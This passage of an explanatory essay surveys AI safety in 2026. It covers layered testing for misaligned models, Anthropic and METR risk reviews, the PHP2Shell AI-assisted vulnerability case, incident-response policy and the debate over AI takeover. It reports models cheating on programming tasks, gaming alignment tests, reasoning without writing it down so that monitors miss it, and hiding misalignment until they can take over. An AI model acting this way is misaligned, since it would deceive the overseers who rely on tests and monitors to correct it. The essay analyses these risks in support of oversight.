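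According to the essay, about half a dozen "largely-independent" tests should be enough even if no single one is reliable, because a model would have to fool all of them at once. In a modest early example from the essay, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and changes to training partly fixed this.

The essay's most serious objection to its own plan is that repeated testing selects for models that pass tests. The size of this problem depends on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose the tests catch 99 percent of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 1 percent of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, about half of the models that pass the same tests will be misaligned.

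Developers don't know which of these situations they are in, but one clue is how many attempts they need to get a model through, which would average about two in the first case and about fifty in the second. A model that passes only after many failures deserves much less trust. The danger is greater if each round of retraining teaches models to evade particular tests, as feedback on their written reasoning can. The essay estimates that excellent tests might still work after thousands of rounds, while two or three mediocre ones could fail after a handful.

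The essay also limits its plan to systems roughly as capable as human experts. Much more capable systems might find ways around the tests that no human would think of, so the essay expresses the hope that by then trustworthy AI systems will be doing much of the safety research.

### How well the bumpers are holding

Anthropic's own risk assessments show how far it trusts these methods. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from its models acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the argument into eight claims. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. If they did, it says catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The argument therefore depends more on Anthropic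 not having such a model than on its ability to stop one.

METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples in the confidential version made it think monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

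The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The bumpers have performed poorly here, although no catastrophe has occurred. Limits on what models can do are a safeguard, and companies are working hard to remove them. Another review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. METR still considered the risk of catastrophe from those models low.

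One of the essay's assumptions also holds less well now. The essay argued that a scheming model would struggle to hide because models could do little reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

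Interpretability could replace some of what developers lose, because it examines a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim to explain fully how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

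Under the bumpers proposal, internal monitoring only has to fail for different reasons than the other tests; it doesn't have to be a primary defence. A model that recognises a test but doesn't write down its reasoning about it could defeat both behavioural testing and monitoring of its written reasoning. Internal monitoring is more likely to catch such a model, so it is probably more useful than its present accuracy suggests. Developers could lose this advantage by training models against the monitors, because the models might learn to evade those too.

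### Company promises and outside assessors

Each company's own rules determine whether it runs all these tests and what it does if a model fails. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had frontier AI safety frameworks, policies that say how they will test their most capable models and which results will trigger stronger protections. Bengio and colleagues give evidence that such rules can matter. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

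However, the frameworks rarely define how much risk is acceptable, and many of their measures are voluntary. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

A company can also drop a safety commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. A promise to pause is valuable mainly when pausing would hurt the company, because that is when a company without one is most likely to continue. There is still a reasonable argument for dropping the commitment, since a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. Competition is also a possible common cause of failure, because a company in a hurry may shorten its tests, loosen its filters and release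 its models more widely all at once.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. Cotra mainly argues that outsiders can't yet check such companies' safety claims properly, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may even score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them.

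Outsiders at least have better access than before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company computers, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. These agreements let OpenAI remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

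The best argument for outside assessors is that Anthropic found the fourth hacking incident while preparing transcripts for METR. People seem to search more carefully when they know someone else will look.

Assessors can still see more than they can tell the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up, which may well be true, but readers then have to trust METR instead of checking its reasoning. If several companies rely on the same few assessors, a mistake in one assessor's methods could affect them all.

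### What the law now requires

The European Union and California have made some of these promises legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They also cover the most capable open-weight models.

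California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Both laws require developers to report serious incidents.

Each law decides which models count as the most capable partly by how much computing was used to train them. That is easy to measure, but it can miss a dangerous model trained efficiently. California's fines are also small for companies of this size, at no more than $1 million per violation.

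California's law mostly holds a company to standards it writes itself. The law forbids a company from breaking its published framework but lets it adopt a weaker one if it publishes and explains the change. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

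## AI-assisted cyberattacks: defence and response at speed

AI-assisted hacking tested layered defence in practice in 2026. Software already had many layers of protection. Developers test their code, researchers report flaws privately, suppliers issue fixes called patches, and security staff watch for intruders. AI helps people find flaws and turn them into attacks much faster, so defenders have less time to act.

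### The adaptation buffer

An adaptation buffer is the time between a dangerous AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when people can prepare defences. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, proposed the idea in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first model with a new capability is expensive to build, but matching it soon becomes much cheaper. Permanently preventing others from obtaining the capability would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls. Restrictions can still delay its spread, but the delay is useful only to the extent that people use it to build defences.

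Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in April 2026 by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations used the model to secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Defenders therefore had about two months before the public could use a comparable model, and longer if the safeguards on Fable 5 held. This head start will certainly end once an open-weight model is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If open-weight models are still less than a year behind the best closed ones, that will happen by about April 2027.

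In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws (turn them into working attacks), about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This seems to help attackers more than defenders, who need to find flaws but can often repair them without building an attack. A working attack can still help defenders by showing them which flaws to repair first.

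### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP, so a single serious flaw in it could cause failures across most of the web. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a server. The table combines the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) with later details from Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The November entry comes from Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

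| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer working on another fault finds the first signs of one of the flaws |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the cause of that flaw |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The reference numbers of both flaws start to circulate online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the repairs a day early; governments and companies take hundreds of websites offline |
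| 23 October | A related flaw becomes public before PHP has repaired it |
| By 26 October | Attacks succeed 35 times against a researcher's decoy servers |
| 19 November | PHP repairs seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete October repair |

The repair came about two years after the first signs of trouble, 71 days after the August reports, and roughly 23 hours after the leak. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone had proved that an attack was possible. The security team had considered several repairs, but each could have broken existing websites, created new ways to crash them, or forced changes on many add-on makers. The team made decisions by consensus but could not agree, and its few experts had other work. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Air traffic controllers near Washington had also warned of a danger for years without getting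 it fixed.

Calif's report ended an argument about how urgent the older flaw was by showing that an outsider could take over a server. From that day, the repair was the top priority for all the foundation's security staff. AI-assisted research mattered more for establishing that urgency than for discovering the flaw.

The case also tests the idea behind Glasswing. Earlier in 2026, before Calif's audit, the foundation had worked with a partner to scan PHP using Claude Mythos, but the flaw was still there in August. Giving defenders a powerful model does little for safety if nobody has time to act on what they learn. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of the team, describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and money. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports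 that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but people still make every decision and work on every patch, so making flaws easier to find can lengthen the queue for repairs.

Funding is part of the problem. Businesses all over the world rely on PHP, but they can use it without paying for its security. The foundation says several people could not have worked full time on the October repair without its funding. As with ambulances in the 1960s, most of the benefit of this layer goes to people who don't pay for it.

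### How the secret got out

Researchers usually keep a software flaw secret until a patch is ready, then publish both together. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Releasing it therefore puts everyone who hasn't installed it at greater risk, whereas an airline that publishes a lesson from a crash doesn't make another crash more likely.

In the PHP case, secrecy lasted ten weeks, then broke down two days before the planned release. A forum user who broke the embargo said they hadn't known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. The foundation says the software supplier Chainguard released the fix to its own users early on 21 October,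 before the official patch. Chainguard didn't respond when Greig asked about this.

None of these people needed to be malicious, and each made the others' mistakes more dangerous. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) calls the process in some ways a model of cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but says it failed at the decisive moment. That seems fair, since ten weeks of secrecy gave the team time to write a repair, and the team lost about a day because of the failure.

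On the evening of 20 October, *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, told organisations to prepare to install a patch as soon as it was released, and to consider disconnecting exposed websites from the internet until they could install it. It gave no technical details of the flaws. Governments across Europe took sites offline the next day. A researcher quoted in *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) feared that with AI, "exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale".

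### Why mass attacks had not followed

By the morning of 26 October, a Dutch research group's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. But nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, then withdrew the claim two days later.

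The 35 successful attacks hit separate decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Karimi had deliberately made them easy targets, so the results show that attacks were possible, but not that they would work reliably elsewhere.

Several layers helped. The patch came out before any known use of the flaws against a real target, and staff at governments and companies installed it overnight (ABC News, *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability*, 2026). Large hosting companies can protect many customers at once. WordPress.com announced on 21 October that its sites were already safe (Stewart, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Taking a site offline works even if the patch is faulty, so this layer is fairly independent of patching, but visitors lose the service.

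Professional restraint was another layer. Calif and a second security firm, Trail of Bits, had working attacks and kept them private. In the second week, the security analyst Sanabria wrote that the attacks other people had published didn't seem to work. Sanabria thought defenders had "lucked out" because the flaws were so hard to exploit.

This kind of luck may not last. The head of Trail of Bits says the firm's attack works on ordinary servers under normal conditions, so sufficiently skilled people can overcome the difficulty. Server settings also vary, so an attack that works on one server may fail on another. This probably slowed attackers down, even though nobody had planned it as a defence.

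Many servers will stay exposed. Greig reports an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15 percent) on old versions that the PHP project no longer fixes. Researchers at the network equipment maker Cisco estimated that around half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. The safety of unpatched systems depends on other layers of defence or on attackers not targeting them.

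The October patch was also incomplete. The related flaw, public since 23 October, was still unpatched on the morning of 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Everyone was therefore vulnerable for almost four weeks, though Sanabria described this flaw as reportedly less worrying.

On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. This is some evidence that mass attacks hadn't followed, since the question would be strange if they had. But a successful response and a false alarm can look much the same afterwards, so it doesn't show that the emergency was imaginary. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed or unreported.

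### The rise in ordinary attacks

The PHP flaws drew more attention than the attacks already under way. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. Resold access weakens an adaptation buffer because it lets criminals use a model long before an open-weight equivalent exists.

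Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026). The daily rate rose almost eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the figure doesn't show how many. The increase is too large to dismiss, although reports can also rise because victims look harder for breaches or because one supplier's mistake affects many companies.

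The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but of the same kinds, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen. This is encouraging for layered defence, because organisations can protect themselves without inventing new layers. But the finding covers only detected attacks, and attacks that get past good practice are more likely to go undetected.

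This has also made weak security practice more dangerous. Suppose each attempt on a poorly protected company has a 1 percent chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 18 percent chance of getting in, and one who makes 200 has an 87 percent chance. An unpatched server that was a tolerable risk when attackers had to do everything by hand may not be tolerable now.

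### The coordination gap

A company can patch its own servers alone, but a larger AI emergency would require several organisations to act together. If a model copied itself to rented computers, for example, its developer, the cloud company and the government would all need to respond. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers have done far less to prepare for such emergencies than to prevent harm. Others can't learn from the developers' safety frameworks how each company would react once an emergency had begun, so the most important conversations might first take place during the crisis.

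Mengesha still considers prevention essential, but argues that even 99 percent reliable prevention would probably not contain every failure. Other dangerous fields have standing arrangements for responding when prevention fails. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The nuclear industry has a common scale for describing accidents, so people in different countries don't have to argue about terms during one.

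Companies have several reasons not to build such arrangements for AI. A developer that delays a product or keeps staff on standby pays the full cost, but everyone benefits, including its competitors. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Precise triggers are expensive to design, and a badly chosen one either causes false alarms, which damage trust, or lets harm build up unnoticed. Someone also has to pay to monitor the warning signs, even in years when nothing happens.

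Mengesha adds evidence from experiments modelled on climate negotiations. Players had to together contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough. Mengesha attributes this to each player becoming less confident that the others will act, and so contributing less. If this is right, developers who disagree about which AI abilities are dangerous may all do too little, even if they would all prefer to cooperate.

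The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write emergency scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and conflicts, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. The public might see the scenarios, but the plans could stay confidential.

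Organisations with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Without these incentives, a company that benefits from being vague would have little reason to file a precise plan, and the registry would suffer from the same vagueness it is supposed to fix.

Such a registry might have helped with the PHP embargo, but only in part. The participants had agreed on a date, but a supplier released the repair early, according to the foundation. A bond might have discouraged that. A plan for leaks, agreed in advance, might also have helped everyone decide faster what to do on 20 October. But no plan would have bound a forum user who didn't know about the embargo.

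The registry would remove only part of the uncertainty in the climate experiments, because it would reveal what other organisations intend to do but not where the danger begins. Mengesha lists further ways it could fail. The scenarios could be too narrow or too broad, companies could file plans they can't carry out, a plan on file could create false confidence, and the industry or the bureaucracy could capture the panel. Mengesha answers that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, and that a start needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. This is a persuasive case for a pilot but a weaker one for relying on the registry, since companies that volunteer are likely to be the ones already taking the problem seriously.

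### What governments would need to be able to do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) tries out a way to identify the abilities that governments would need in an AI crisis. Instead of planning for the most likely disaster, planners imagine many different emergencies and look for abilities that would help in most of them. The weakness of planning for the most likely disaster showed in the UK, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not prepare for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

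The researchers used 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They made the scenarios as varied as possible, because using too many of one kind skews the plans towards that kind. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that US officials used for national planning in the 2000s were about terrorism. For each ability, the researchers asked whether a scenario called for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.

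| Question | Provisional result |
|---|---|
| Can governments improvise? | For 12 of the 13 abilities rated, mostly not |
| Where is improvisation easiest? | Biological attacks and cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do some of the work |
| What helps in the most scenarios without backfiring? | Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries |
| What most often stops a crisis outright? | Containing AI systems already in use, though only in about a third of scenarios |

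The most worrying result is that some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them. Such abilities are parts of one layer, like a fire brigade's hydrants and hoses, because the response fails if any one is missing. A government that needed 12 abilities could therefore be fairly good at each and still be quite likely to fail. If each worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, the figure would be 89 percent.

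These results are very preliminary. The researchers identified 65 abilities but rated only 13, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. They say the specific ranking is tentative. They also assumed a generally competent government and didn't measure what any real one can do, so the study can't show that the United Kingdom or the United States is unprepared. For now, the study is useful mainly for its method.

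Two of its recommendations are easy enough to follow anyway. Governments could name the institution that will lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check whether officials already have working contacts at AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, which found that people had built such networks during the crises instead of before them.

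### Incident reports and the US–China channel

Governments can't respond to an AI emergency they don't know about, so they need developers to report serious incidents, as California already requires. New York will require this from January 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a similar duty under the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026.

California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law sets 72 hours. In the PHP case, less than a day passed between the leak and the patch. A report after 15 days can help investigators learn from an incident, but it would often arrive too late for anyone to contain it.

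The recipient of a report must also be able to act on it. Mengesha and colleagues object that the laws specify what developers must send but not how the state will check the report, trace the cause or limit the damage. Aviation authorities can ground a fleet after an accident report, but an office that receives a report about an escaped AI model may have no power to make a cloud company switch off the computers the model is using.

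An AI incident may also cross borders, and officials could mistake an accident or a criminal attack for an act by a rival state. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mengesha had argued that a global agreement was unrealistic for now and that countries should begin with smaller arrangements, including bilateral ones. The channel is one such arrangement, but its usefulness will depend on whether either government is willing to report an embarrassing failure in time to act on it.

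## Whether incremental defence can keep up with speed and scale

Building safety layers by trial and error requires time to respond to a harm and learn from it. Long before advanced AI existed, researchers were arguing about whether new technologies allow that time.

### Trial and error or foresight

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies usually become safer by trying new things, making mistakes and recovering from them. He called this strategy "resilience", and he included in it learning from harm as well as surviving and recovering from it. He contrasted it with "anticipation", which means regulating each trial in advance so that no mistake happens.

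Anticipation works only if people know what harm is coming, how likely it is and how to prevent it. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky think people often can't know this. Trial and error relies instead on wealth, knowledge and organisation, which also help with dangers nobody predicted. *Risk and Safety* cites an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every workplace hazard, so rules that slow growth can also lead to deaths.

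Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it, and agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. His theory also depends on failures staying small, because it holds that a whole system stays safe when its parts take risks and some fail. Other airlines learn from one airline's crash, but this stops working if one part's failure can destroy the whole system. Wildavsky recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses", but a contagious pathogen can spread widely from even a small release.

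Short (1990) accepts much of this in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book and several others. But he objects to Wildavsky's inference that the safety benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers because society had become safer while adopting new hazards. Short replies that some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. He also points out that Wildavsky paid little attention to who bears the harm, though people hurt by someone else's experiment may not care that the average person gained from it.

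David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, was less confident that people could correct their mistakes in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could have changed its design easily, but nobody could foresee its effect on city air. That effect is now well known, but cities have come to depend on cars.

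Collingridge's remedy was also a kind of trial and error. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that he wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply, and to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He and Wildavsky therefore disagreed less about the value of learning from mistakes than about how often a technology allows it.

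By this standard, how a company releases an AI model matters as much as what the model can do. Releasing an open-weight model is never a small step in Collingridge's sense, even if the model is only slightly better than the last one, because nobody can recall it.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said was impossible. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out how much monitoring air pollution was worth. This is a good objection to keeping every technology flexible, but it has less force for AI and engineered pathogens. People can't say exactly how these will fail, but they know enough about how severe the failures could be to justify spending money on the ability to reverse course.

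### How delay turns into damage

Speed and scale threaten a layered regime in different ways. If a harm spreads fast, the response may come too late. If it is large enough, nobody may be left to learn from it, or the damage may be more than any society would accept for the sake of the lesson.

For a harm that doubles at a steady rate, the growth before anyone acts is

growth = 2^(response delay ÷ doubling time)

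If an outbreak doubles in size every 3 days, a 30-day delay allows ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth. A 15-day delay allows five, or 32-fold growth. An outbreak that began with 100 infected people would reach about 100,000 after 30 days and 3,200 after 15.

| Response delay | Doubling every day | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 8-fold | 2-fold | 1.2-fold |
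| 15 days | 33,000-fold | 32-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 30 days | 1 billion-fold | 1,000-fold | 8-fold |

Slowing the spread works as well as responding sooner. If masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time from 3 days to 6, a 30-day delay would allow only 32-fold growth, the same as a 15-day delay without those measures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that something else must eventually stop the harm, since a slower outbreak still grows.

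The formula can also be used to compare prevention with response. If infections double every 3 days, starting with a tenth as many reduces the later total by roughly as much as responding ten days earlier.

City fires also grow exponentially at first, and cities brought them under control by responding sooner and slowing the spread. Exponential growth alone therefore doesn't make incremental defence fail, but cities took centuries to build these layers and burned many times in the meantime.

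Real harms never grow exponentially for long, because they run out of targets or people change their behaviour. The Slammer computer worm of January 2003 is an extreme case. Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected computers at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. No human response could have kept up. But only about 75,000 computers were available to infect, and the worm could not infect machines whose owners had installed a patch released six months earlier. Although it spread faster than any epidemic, people recovered and learned from it.

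### Where a response can work at all

A fast response helps only if the harm passes through a stage at which someone can stop it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three ways a harm can become global.

| Kind of risk | How it grows | Example | What a response can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | It is already huge when people can first react | Asteroid strike | Almost nothing |
| Leverage | A few steps multiply the damage enormously | False alarm that starts a nuclear war | Block one of the steps, if people have found it in advance |
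| Cascading | Many moderate steps follow each other | Epidemic | Stop or slow the spread, preferably early |

A cascade gives defenders the most chances to stop it, but they can still lose those chances. It may go unnoticed, as when people spread a disease long before they feel ill. It may make cooperation harder by cutting communications or destroying trust. It may also move too fast. As an example of speed, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention sudden moves in share prices caused by trading algorithms, though they note later research suggesting that most of these came from one large order and weren't cascades.

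They also advise planners to make sure that a disaster can't disable the response to it, for example by keeping a paper copy of the plan for a power cut. The emergency centre at Fukushima failed in this way when it lost power and communications.

An engineered pandemic is a cascading risk, so detection and medical response are worth funding even if they are imperfect. AI is harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a system that unexpectedly learns to improve itself and then acts against people. If a single improvement in an algorithm triggers this, it is a leverage risk, and the best defence is a check before that step, such as a review before a developer starts a large training run. If the system improves through many smaller steps, it is a rapid cascade, so monitoring and the power to shut it down matter more. Nobody knows which is more likely, which is a reason to build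 both kinds of defence.

### Learning before the next generation arrives

A safety regime that responds to a harm in time must also learn from it before the technology changes. This is no easier when the harm develops slowly. If airlines take two years to adopt a fix and their aircraft fly for thirty, the fix protects passengers for 28 years. Anthropic took seven months to find the fourth of its hacking incidents. If a developer replaces a model after eight months, a lesson that takes seven months to learn protects that model's users for only one month.

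Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, compares AI with aviation in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Aviation took fifty years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre to roughly a hundredth of their earlier level, and Barak says AI doesn't have that long. He likens its progress to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. An AI system can also go wrong in far more ways than an aircraft, so no single figure can track its safety as accident rates do for aviation.

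A hundredfold fall in airline risk over fifty years means the risk halved about every seven and a half years. If AI safety improved at that pace and developers released a new generation of models every six months, the risk from AI would halve once every fifteen generations. AI developers would therefore have to learn much faster than airlines did, or carry most of their lessons from one model to the next.

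Barak expects many lessons from current AI systems to apply to future ones because he thinks future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of today's. This is plausible for faults such as cheating on programming tasks, which developers have seen in one model after another. It is harder to know whether lessons from models that can't cause a catastrophe will hold for models that can.

### The failure that allows no second attempt

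Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such lessons can't be trusted. They say developers have to align an AI while it is still too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and the first real test is whether the alignment holds once it is strong enough to do either. As Yudkowsky had put it in his earlier list *AGI Ruin*, "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

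The argument holds even if AI abilities grow smoothly, because at some point an AI still goes from having no realistic chance of taking over to having one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before that point to testing a future dictator. A town could make Bob its mock dictator and see whether he abuses his position. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with an army.

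They accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt in conditions they could not test, as with some space probes. Those engineers had precise theories of how their machines worked, and AI researchers have nothing comparable.

Barak replied in the discussion of his post *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he expects developers to deploy a long series of AI "Bobs", first as interns, then as managers, then perhaps as mayors. For the disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. A model that wanted power would also have to care enough about its successors to wait for one of them to seize power. If many copies each had to decide whether to act, some would probably move too early and get caught. Barak does not think alignment will succeed by default, but he thinks that if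 it fails, people will have had "many shots and missed them all".

One commenter answered with a scenario in which misaligned models can reliably hide their misalignment above one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study misalignment only in models below the first level, which may behave differently because they are bad at hiding it. The researchers' methods would have to work up to the second level without being tested in between.

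Each side therefore relies on an assumption about how much models can hide. Barak must assume that people will see dangerous intentions before they become fatal, and will act on what they see. Yudkowsky and Soares must assume that the failures people see will reveal too little about the fatal one. The evidence from 2026 supports Barak on visible failures, because researchers discovered that models had broken into real systems during tests. It gives much less reason to think that researchers would catch a model that was hiding something, because models increasingly recognise tests and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

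The second half of Barak's assumption is also doubtful, because people may not learn from a series of warnings even when they have the chance. Air traffic controllers near Washington and residents of Wang Fuk Court saw the danger and reported it, but the people in charge did not act.

Another comment on Barak's post describes AI safety as a repeated game that people can lose only once. If each generation of models has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster nobody can recover from, the chance of at least one such disaster over 20 generations is about 33 percent, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If developers instead halve the risk with each generation, the total stays below 4 percent however many generations follow. Incremental safety can therefore work even when recovery is impossible, but only if the risk per generation keeps falling quickly.

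To test whether incremental defence can keep up, one commenter proposed that developers almost eliminate the failures of today's models, such as lying in their reasoning or deleting users' code, before they build stronger ones. Another commenter warned that driving a measured failure to zero may only teach models to hide it. The proposal is still useful if someone other than the developer designs the measurements and keeps some of them secret.

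### A vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on how many people can cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery, somebody in a population of billions would have used one.

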